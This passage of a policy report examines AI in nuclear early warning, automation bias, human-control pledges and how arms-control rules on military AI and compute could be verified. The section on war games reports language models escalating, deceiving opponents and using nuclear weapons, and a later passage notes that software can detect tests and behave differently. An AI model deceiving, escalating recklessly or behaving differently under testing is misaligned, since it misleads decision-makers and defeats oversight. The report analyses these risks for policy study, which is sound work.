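Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are very rare, just as the munition that searched for one launcher among 300 lorries mostly picked out lorries. The following figures are illustrative because the true error rates are secret.

Suppose a system has to assess 1,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests and odd reflections of sunlight, and one real attack in a century. It classifies 99.9 per cent of both correctly. Over the century, it would raise 100 false alarms from 100,000 harmless events and almost certainly detect the real attack, so only one alarm in 101 would be real.

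| Warning system | Real alarms in a century | False alarms in a century | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 99.9% of harmless events | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| Dismisses 99.99% of harmless events | 1 | 10 | About 9% |
| Dismisses 99.9%, and a separate radar then rules out 99% of the false alarms | 1 | 1 | About 50% |

The last row assumes that the radar confirms the real attack and that its errors are independent of the first system's. If the same AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could cause errors in both readings, and the second check would be much less useful than it appeared.

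An alarm deserves to be taken more seriously in a crisis. Over 1,000 hypothetical weeks of high tension, each with 20 harmless events and a 1 per cent chance of a real attack, the system would raise 20 false alarms from 20,000 harmless events and detect about ten attacks. One alarm in three would then be real, which is far too many to ignore, but two in three would still be false.

A president who is told that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" may conclude that an attack is 99.9 per cent certain. To work out the chance that the attack is real, somebody also has to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. The sensors can't supply that estimate, because it depends on politics, the rival's intentions and other world events.

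### What Stanislav Petrov knew in 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre outside Moscow, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

Petrov reasoned much as the calculation suggests. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had never been sure that the alarm was false.

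People who want to keep humans in charge often cite Petrov's case, which shows how an officer can use knowledge that a warning system lacks. But it is only one case, and another officer might have passed the alarm on. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, so his superiors might have rejected the warning themselves. A supporter of AI could add that a better program, trained on reflections from clouds, might not have raised the alarm.

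### Experiments on trusting machines

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues tested how people behave when a highly reliable machine gets something wrong. They gave students a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that pointed out important events and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments.

The students without the computer did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to report, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew were accurate contradicted it. In a warning centre, these errors would mean overlooking a real attack or believing a false alarm.

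Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. An introductory course on AI might therefore make officers more confident in it without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

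Neither experiment involved nuclear officers, who train for years and work in teams with strict procedures. They might resist bad advice better than students do. But they would have only minutes to judge an event that none of them had ever experienced, with far more at stake.

### Language models in war games

Other studies have language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In every game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country. They chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic messages to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences.

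All five models the team tested tended to escalate, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable jumps, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The one model without the safety training that companies give their public chatbots was the most erratic. All five are now several generations old.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with details of the scenario.

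The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash into simulated nuclear crises totaling more than 300 turns. The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about their opponents' thinking. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, and Payne concluded that the taboo against using nuclear weapons was "no impediment" to escalation.

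Payne ran every game in English, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether cultural associations in Japanese training data make a model more restrained when it is prompted in Japanese. If the language of a question can change the answer, a government would be unwise to treat it as stable strategic advice.

These games are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. A model that plays a president in a game may treat nuclear weapons as one more move, because nobody dies. The researchers also let the models decide, which no nuclear power has proposed. The results are more relevant to an officer who asks a model to draft a list of options. If the model favours escalation, the list may too, and the officer could choose freely from it without noticing the bias.

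### Three versions of human control

In a 2022 paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the work that comes before a decision, such as judging whether an attack is under way.

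The United States included similar wording in the first version of its declaration on responsible military AI, in February 2023, but removed it from the revised version that November.

At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's text, which used the wider Western wording. China was apparently more willing to accept a short statement about the final decision in a meeting with the United States.

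A year later, the General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

| Commitment | Who supports it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
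| November 2024 statement | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 resolution | 118 states that voted for it | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI |

None of the three is legally binding, and Russia has not joined either pledge.

### Why the nuclear powers rejected the resolution

The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to share information about these policies voluntarily. Mexico had consulted other governments since July 2025 and kept the text modest. When it presented the draft, it stressed that the draft would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

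The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all the nuclear weapon states opposed the text or abstained, so China did not vote for it either.

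In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), Britain, France and the United States jointly complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and they repeated their own promise of human control. They voted against a text that cited this pledge with approval, even though they did not object to the principle. The Assembly had mentioned some benefits, but only for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, and it did not mention early warning.

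Australia had the same complaint about balance but voted in favour. It wanted to show that other countries expect people to control the decision and expect nuclear powers to be open about their policies.

Russia's delegate raised a more fundamental objection, calling the initiative "clearly premature" because states have not agreed on what AI or human control means. The delegate also said any promise would be open to different interpretations. Russia thought it counterproductive to discuss nuclear AI separately from other strategic stability issues, and wanted nuclear-armed states to lead the discussion.

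The point about separation has some merit, because AI that helps a conventional force find mobile launchers can threaten a nuclear arsenal. A former commander of US nuclear forces also spoke in 2024 of integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. This is a reason to do more than the resolution asks, but it doesn't show that a government couldn't promise now to keep people in charge of its own launch decisions, using its own definition of control.

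### The discussion in 2026

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026, which RSIS considers a useful platform for further talks. The Assembly also encouraged work on the subject at meetings of parties to relevant treaties. The NPT's 2026 review conference was an obvious place for this work, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty, and the Western pledge dates from the previous conference.

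The NPT is a limited forum for extending that pledge. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's review conferences also work by consensus, which allowed Russia to block the final document in 2022.

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reject nuclear weapons altogether, and none of them has any. On 4 December 2026, at the end of the treaty's first review conference, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries did.

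### Would a few minutes of approval count as control?

In the case of the missile launcher near a market town, the enemy's warning software flagged a conventional strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Suppose the software also estimates that the attack is real and ranks three responses, and the president has six minutes to decide and approves the top-ranked response.

This meets the US–China standard because a person made the decision. The 2022 pledge is harder to satisfy. If no analyst examined the sensor data before the estimate reached the president, people did not control an action critical to informing the decision. But the three governments did not define "critical" or "involvement", so one of them could argue that an officer who forwarded the estimate was involved. The Assembly's resolution would also require someone to oversee the warning system, though it doesn't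 specify how.

Long before AI, leaders expected to have only minutes to make a nuclear decision, so a short deadline alone can't be the test of human control. If it were, the nuclear powers' existing plans would often fail too. AI changes how much of what the president sees is a machine's interpretation, and whether anyone can challenge that interpretation in time. A president who sees only a percentage and a ranked list has very little to check them against, whereas Petrov could compare the 1983 missile alarm with what he knew about American strategy, the satellites' record and the radar.

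The president's approval would be a better check if the president also received sensor data that the same software had not processed, along with the system's record of false alarms. A staff member could be assigned to argue that the alarm is false. Above all, the president would need to be able to wait, which depends on having weapons that would survive the attack. A country that expects to lose its submarines and launchers may feel forced to act on the first warning, whoever has the authority to decide.

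## Can compliance be verified?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite. Autonomous weapons are much harder to count, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks on its own can be the same machine running different software. An army could load a target profile for an armed person into a munition that normally attacks missile launchers, use it, and restore the old profile before any inspector arrived.

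In 1987 the INF Treaty banned intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. The SS-20 looked the same as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but carried different warheads, so inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements like this one, which other trained experts can confirm. No instrument can measure whether a program will wait for a human order. Researchers are learning to reverse-engineer neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz don't think the methods yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

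Software also changes faster than hardware. A country that wants to exceed a limit on missiles has to build them, which takes years and gives its rivals time to notice, whereas a software update could make a thousand drones autonomous overnight. The US national commission on AI described arms control of such weapons as "currently technically unverifiable", though it also wanted research to change that. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann disputes this verdict in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing a treaty.

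### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states rarely agree to limit weapons largely because inspectors would see more than whether a state is complying. They consider this a larger obstacle than fear of secret cheating, since a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. For an agreement to be possible, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a large military advantage.

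Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the would-be cheat keeps a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is therefore the most a state that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

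Suppose λ is 10 per cent, G is 100, k is 1 and S is 20. The temptation is 9. If spies and satellites would catch 20 per cent of attempts, the expected loss is 5.6, so the state cheats. If inspections raised the detection rate to 50 per cent and changed nothing else, the expected loss would be 11 and the deal would hold. But inspectors who can find hidden weapons may also learn which bases are poorly defended, and if that would make a war easier for a rival to win, the inspected state has good reason to keep them out.

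Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could watch being built. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

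The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more other secrets an inspector might learn.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
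|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans demanded inspections to tell the two apart, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets still launched from large, well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

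Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the group of technologies with almost no arms control agreements. Inspectors would have to examine a program's code to tell what it is for, and governments would refuse to show that code because related code runs in other weapons and in commercial products. The forecast rests on only five technologies in that group and on the researchers' own ratings. It may also understate the problem for autonomous weapons. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector can tell a military drone from a civilian one, which at least carries no warhead. An inspector enforcing a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to tell a banned military drone from a permitted one, and both could carry warheads.

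One proposal is to limit what states do with military AI, since outsiders can observe the effects of an action more easily than a capability. The drawback is that others can respond only after the damage is done.

Politics also affects how much inspection states accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that social unrest or a change of leadership can make an agreement possible. Governments that had expected to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification.

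### What an outsider would have to see

The proposals for military AI would require inspectors to establish quite different facts.

| Proposed rule | What inspectors would need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Which target profiles a weapon has used, and whether a person approved each attack | Soldiers can change a profile in minutes |
| Limits on area and duration | Where each weapon searched and for how long | The army holds the flight data |
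| People decide on nuclear use | Who or what assessed the warning and gave the order | States guard these systems more closely than almost any others |
| A voluntary declaration of policy | Whether officers follow the policy | Publication proves only that the policy exists |
| A cap on large AI training runs | How many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they computed | Small computing sites look like ordinary buildings |

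Researchers have worked on parts of the verification problem for years. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), an early attempt to define the task, suggested methods for inspections and continuous checks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested several ways around software's invisibility, including limits on weapons' physical features and on the computers that train AI.

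### Inspecting and testing the weapon

Altmann notes that a ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and missile attachment points under the wings. He thinks it is too late for such a ban. About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and would not give them up.

Inspectors could in principle check compliance with a narrower ban by reading a drone's control software. Armies would consider this far too intrusive, and Altmann adds that they could upload a version with an autonomous attack mode soon after the inspectors left. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack on its own.

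Physical limits are more promising for some rules. A munition whose battery lasts twenty minutes can't search a province for a week, whatever its software, and an inspector can measure the battery's capacity. A sensor that detects only large metal objects would be little use for hunting people on foot. An army could replace either part, but refitting a thousand munitions takes more time and more people than updating their software. Armies would also have to give up some lawful uses, since a camera that can recognise a person can also help a munition avoid hitting one.

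Inspectors could also watch the army fly the munition over a test range with launchers, lorries and human-shaped dummies, and record what it attacked. A good result would show only how that version behaved that day. Software can also detect a test and behave differently, as it did in Volkswagen diesel cars that cut their pollution during emissions checks. And a realistic test would show foreign observers which decoys fool the munition, so the army would want to make the test easy.

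A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, is one way to connect the test with the weapons in service. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Inspectors could note the hash of the software they saw tested and later compare it with the hashes of the software on munitions in a depot, without reading the software itself. They would still have to trust that each reported hash comes from the software the munition actually runs, and that this software isn't replaced after they leave.

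### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann's alternative is to check attacks after they happen. He and the American physicist Mark Gubrud worked out the method for a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled ones. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both might need a physical key to use the weapon.
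2. When the operator orders an attack, a computer calculates a hash of the record. The army keeps the record itself.
3. A "glass box" stores the hash with the exact time. Its designers publish its hardware and software, so every party knows what it does.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs the moment of firing. The order must come before the shot.
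5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and collect the hashes. A thief who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks.
6. Later, the organisation asks for the full record of a particular attack and recalculates the hash. If the codes match, nobody has altered the record since the attack.

Altmann suggests waiting until the record no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. The organisation could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicions, for example that a drone reacted faster than any person could, or that a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control. The UN's Advisory Board saw a diagram of the method in a 2014 presentation. Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little because armies already routinely record remote attacks.

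The method balances transparency and security well, since the army reveals the details of only a few old attacks. But a matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed. If soldiers staged the video or fed the station false data, the hash would still match. The weapon's own log makes faking harder, because the two records have to agree.

Weapons that destroy themselves in an attack also make verification difficult. A loitering munition would have to send its data to the control station just before it hit the target, and an enemy who jammed the radio link would block this evidence as well as the operator's commands. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy, so data would be missing most often where inspectors had most reason for suspicion. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and devise rules for such weapons.

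The two-tier treaty that Austria, Brazil and others want is more complicated to check than the ban this system was designed for, because it would allow an autonomous munition to attack a launcher without an operator's order. Instead of an order, the munition's records would have to contain the target profile, the search boundaries, the flight path and the sensor images from the moment of attack. These records could show that a munition searched for forty minutes when its limit was twenty, or that it struck a person.

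Sealed records could also help inspectors check how officers use software that recommends targets. Their time stamps would show how long an officer looked at each recommendation. If states agreed on a minimum time for checking a target, inspectors could tell whether an army had kept to it, though not whether the officer had been paying attention.

### How many records to check

An army at war might carry out tens of thousands of drone strikes, so inspectors would have to rely on samples. If 1 per cent of attacks break the rule, the chance that 100 random records all show no breach is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Checking 100 records therefore gives about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and checking 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance.

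Rare breaches are much harder to find. If only one attack in 1,000 breaks the rule, inspectors who check 300 records have a 26 per cent chance of finding a breach, and they would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. A single breach could also be an honest mistake, so the treaty would have to specify how many breaches amount to a violation by the state.

These figures hold only if the records are complete. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them illegal, and withholds the records of 90 of the illegal ones. The remaining 9,910 records include 10 illegal attacks, and a sample of 300 has only about a one-in-four chance of including any of them. If the army withholds all 100, no sample, however large, will include an illegal attack.

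Inspectors therefore need a list of attacks that doesn't come from the army. They could count registered munitions before and after a campaign and ask for a record of each missing one. They could also collect strikes from news reports, satellite images and videos posted online, and ask for the matching records. An army that had withheld one record in ten at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being able to produce all the records for 60 such strikes. But a cheating army would choose to hide attacks that nobody had filmed. Inspectors also couldn't always tell from a video whose drone it was.

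### A person in the nuclear chain

Checking records after the fact doesn't work for the promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because the records would be of little use after a nuclear launch.

Before a launch, inspectors would have to examine the warning software, the communications and the procedures for giving an order. A rival could use the same information to deceive the sensors or cut the president off from the forces, which makes this an especially clear case of Coe and Vaynman's problem. A government could demonstrate a drill in which officers question every alarm, but it could not prove that no other mode of operation existed.

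The problem may be getting worse. Intrusive nuclear inspections have been possible partly because nuclear technology is separate from most other military activities. Fujimoto and Benz note that a US plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI to analyse the data, includes nuclear command and control. An inspector who followed the nuclear data would then see much of the conventional force as well.

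Governments can make their promises to comply more believable, for instance by publishing their procedures or discussing them with rivals. These steps are evidence of intention but fall well short of verification.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

The most detailed recent work on verification is about the large computers that train the most powerful AI models. Advanced chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a big data centre uses as much electricity as a town. A limit on large training runs would therefore give inspectors something to measure.

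Anyone verifying compliance would first need to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) judges it feasible to track new chips from the factory, because one Taiwanese company makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the special memory they need. Chips that governments or companies already own are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Many of the others probably belong to known companies, but perhaps a million remain unaccounted for.

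Satellites could find some hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match its computing power:

| Size in H100 chips | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 10-megawatt site with cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor cooling units |

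In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, outsiders couldn't rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider rogue data centres difficult to detect and recommend tracking chips instead.

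Whether the hidden sites matter depends on the limit set for a single training run, and proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them reach the lower limit in about a month, on a site that could pass for a small hospital. To reach the upper limit, 10,000 chips would need almost eight years and 100,000 would need about nine and a half months. Inspectors therefore have a fair chance of enforcing the upper limit but little chance of enforcing the lower one. Enforcement also gets harder over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

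**Checking a chip's location.** An inspector can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how US officials could use this to find smuggled chips. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a fast reply proves a chip is nearby, because a cheat can't speed up a reply, but a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because a cheat can delay it.

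**Checking what a data centre computed.** Several methods could show whether a data centre is doing what its owner declared, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares what each requires inspectors to trust. A secure area inside the chip can certify its own work quickly, but inspectors must trust the chip's maker, which would be awkward in an agreement between the United States and China if one side's companies made most of the chips. A cryptographic proof can avoid that dependence but takes a lot of computation. In a third method, the developer saves copies of a model during training, and inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stages to check that the results match. This takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance, like the sampling of attack records.

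Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic in a way both sides can trust. This would not cover undeclared computers.

Most of the hardware for verifying compliance isn't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, including counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of training, are the least developed. The counters might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Physical inspections are possible now. Programs that recognise AI training from power use and network traffic have been 95 per cent accurate in cooperative data centres, but Ansari found no systematic test of them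 against an owner who disguises the work.

None of this would do much to verify rules on autonomous weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that recognises missile launchers may need only a few chips for a few days. Limits on large training runs could restrict the most capable general models that armies use for planning and intelligence, but a drone that finds and attacks people would not need such a model.

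### Surprise inspections, public evidence and insiders

When routine checks leave doubts, a state might demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. These inspections work best when the evidence is hard to move, such as a chemical plant or 10,000 chips, and poorly when it is a file that a soldier can delete before the inspectors arrive. States may also hesitate to demand one, since a failed search is embarrassing and can prompt a demand in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no state has ever requested one.

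Researchers can gather public evidence without the accused government's permission by examining wreckage, comparing videos with satellite images and interviewing witnesses. A munition without a radio receiver, for example, could not have taken orders in flight, although somebody might have chosen its target before launch. Gubrud and Altmann want an independent group to gather such evidence, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for two other treaties. The group could often establish that a drone killed a farmer, but it would usually need the army's data to establish that no person had approved the attack.

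Insiders may know about violations, and Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use. They consider the effect uncertain, since it depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are. If each participant had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others, a secret data centre with 50 staff who knew about the violation would have about a 64 per cent chance of exposure within the year. A team of five maintaining a hidden attack mode would have less than a 10 per cent chance. In a country that jails whistleblowers, the chance that any one person reports a violation may be close to zero.

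Baker and colleagues propose combining six methods of verification: whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence, chip security features, network devices and physical sensors such as power meters. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The combination is stronger than any single method only if the methods have different weaknesses. A government that controls its engineers, data centres and chip suppliers might defeat several at once.

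### Using AI to check other treaties

AI is more useful for verifying agreements about large physical objects. A satellite company may photograph thousands of military sites a week, far more than human analysts can study. Software can compare each picture with earlier ones of the same site and flag a new silo, a missing bomber or unusual traffic at a test site. Such monitoring has mattered more since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. No treaty now gives either country's inspectors access to the other's missile bases.

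The Advisory Board suggested further uses of technology in the 2025 United Nations report. Blockchains, shared ledgers that are hard to alter unnoticed, could help track weapons in storage. Secure data analysis could let governments share information in real time with less risk of misunderstanding, and robots could support inspections.

Automated searches also produce false alarms, as missile-warning systems do. Analysts have far more time to check them than a president would have during a missile warning, but a government might be tempted to publish an alert before anyone had checked it. A state that was cheating could also learn what the software detects, then build decoys or disguise a real launcher as something the software ignores.

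AI can help count missiles, tanks and large data centres in satellite images, but it can't reveal what isn't visible from space, such as whether a drone on a runway will fire without human permission.

### Which rules outsiders can check

States could verify some limits on military AI now if they agreed to inspections, including limits on the number and size of drones, their batteries and some of their sensors. Outsiders can also check whether a government has published a policy or announced a launch. Very large data centres are easy to detect unless they are hidden, so a loose cap on AI training could be partly verified, but inspectors would need access to confirm what the computers inside are doing.

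Sealed records could make it possible to check whether a weapon stayed within limits on how long and how far it searches, and whether a person approved each attack on people. The mathematics already exists, but states would need to build the "glass box" recorders, let hostile experts try to cheat them, and then accept inspectors at their bases. Tighter control of AI training will probably take longer because it depends on new chips that are not yet widely installed.

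Inspectors can't verify a ban on possessing software that could target people, or a promise that no machine will make a nuclear decision, because they can't prove that a hidden mode or an extra file doesn't exist. Supporters of a treaty could partly avoid this problem by requiring armies to keep sealed records of attacks. An army that could not produce a record would then have broken the treaty, whether or not anyone could show what its drone had decided.

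## Would rules hold without the major military powers?

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can stay in the CCW, where either the United States or Russia can block a protocol when the current mandate ends in 2028. They could instead negotiate in a forum that decides by vote, but the countries building the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

Campaigners mostly favour leaving the forum. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) called for a process outside it, and Løvold repeated the call on the day the November 2026 conference ended. Stop Killer Robots cares less about which forum is used than about getting started, and wants willing states to go ahead without the others.

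Governments have been more cautious. The seven countries that wanted a treaty within a year asked for a protocol inside the CCW (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the most committed states are "increasingly prepared" to move to another forum (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He adds that whether they do depends on whether the next two years of drafting achieve anything, and on whether treaty supporters have the will to move if they don't.

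### How earlier bans got around consensus

The CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines in the 1990s but did not ban them. Seventy-five governments that wanted a ban met in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return to sign a ban before the end of 1997. They held four preparatory conferences, agreed on the text in Oslo in September 1997, and opened it for signature that December.

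Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. When the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, Norway announced on the last day that it would start separate talks on one. Forty-six states endorsed the goal of a treaty in February 2007, and 107 adopted the convention in Dublin in May 2008.

Both conferences could have adopted changes by a two-thirds vote, but Human Rights Watch notes that neither needed to. The entry conditions probably mattered more. To take full part in the Oslo landmine talks, a government had to sign a declaration committing it to finishing a treaty that year. Governments that didn't sign could only observe. Norway's group also kept control of the draft and didn't use square brackets to mark disputed text.

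The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons took a third route, through the General Assembly, which voted in 2016 to convene a negotiating conference open to any UN member. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the conference adopted the treaty despite one vote against and one abstention.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons already have enough states to begin negotiations. Ninety-eight states backed a binding instrument at the Review Conference, more than took part in the first meeting on landmines or endorsed the first declaration on cluster munitions. Supporters still need a government to host the talks, draft the text and put up with complaints from powerful allies, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions.

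### What changed outside the landmine treaty

Supporters of such treaties claim that they influence even the countries that reject them. The landmine treaty has existed for a quarter of a century, which is long enough to test that claim.

The Mine Ban Treaty has had a clear effect on its members. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign to ban landmines, 94 of them have destroyed a total of more than 55 million antipersonnel mines. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks more than a decade after their deadlines for destroying them.

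Production has also fallen. More than 50 countries once made these mines. By 2025 the Monitor listed 12 that still made them or had not ruled it out, all of them outside the treaty. Four of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Governments sold mines openly before the treaty, but the Monitor's latest findings on trade were limited to two American transfers to Ukraine and an Iranian advertisement.

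The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but for years behaved almost as if it had. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the country made no new antipersonnel mines, used such mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more for mine clearance than any other country. This is the best evidence for the supporters' claim.

It doesn't prove that the treaty was the cause. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the campaign against mines was already changing policy. American forces also had other weapons and rarely needed to hold a long front line. And the restraint was easy to undo. President Biden approved transfers to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographical limits on American use with a memo.

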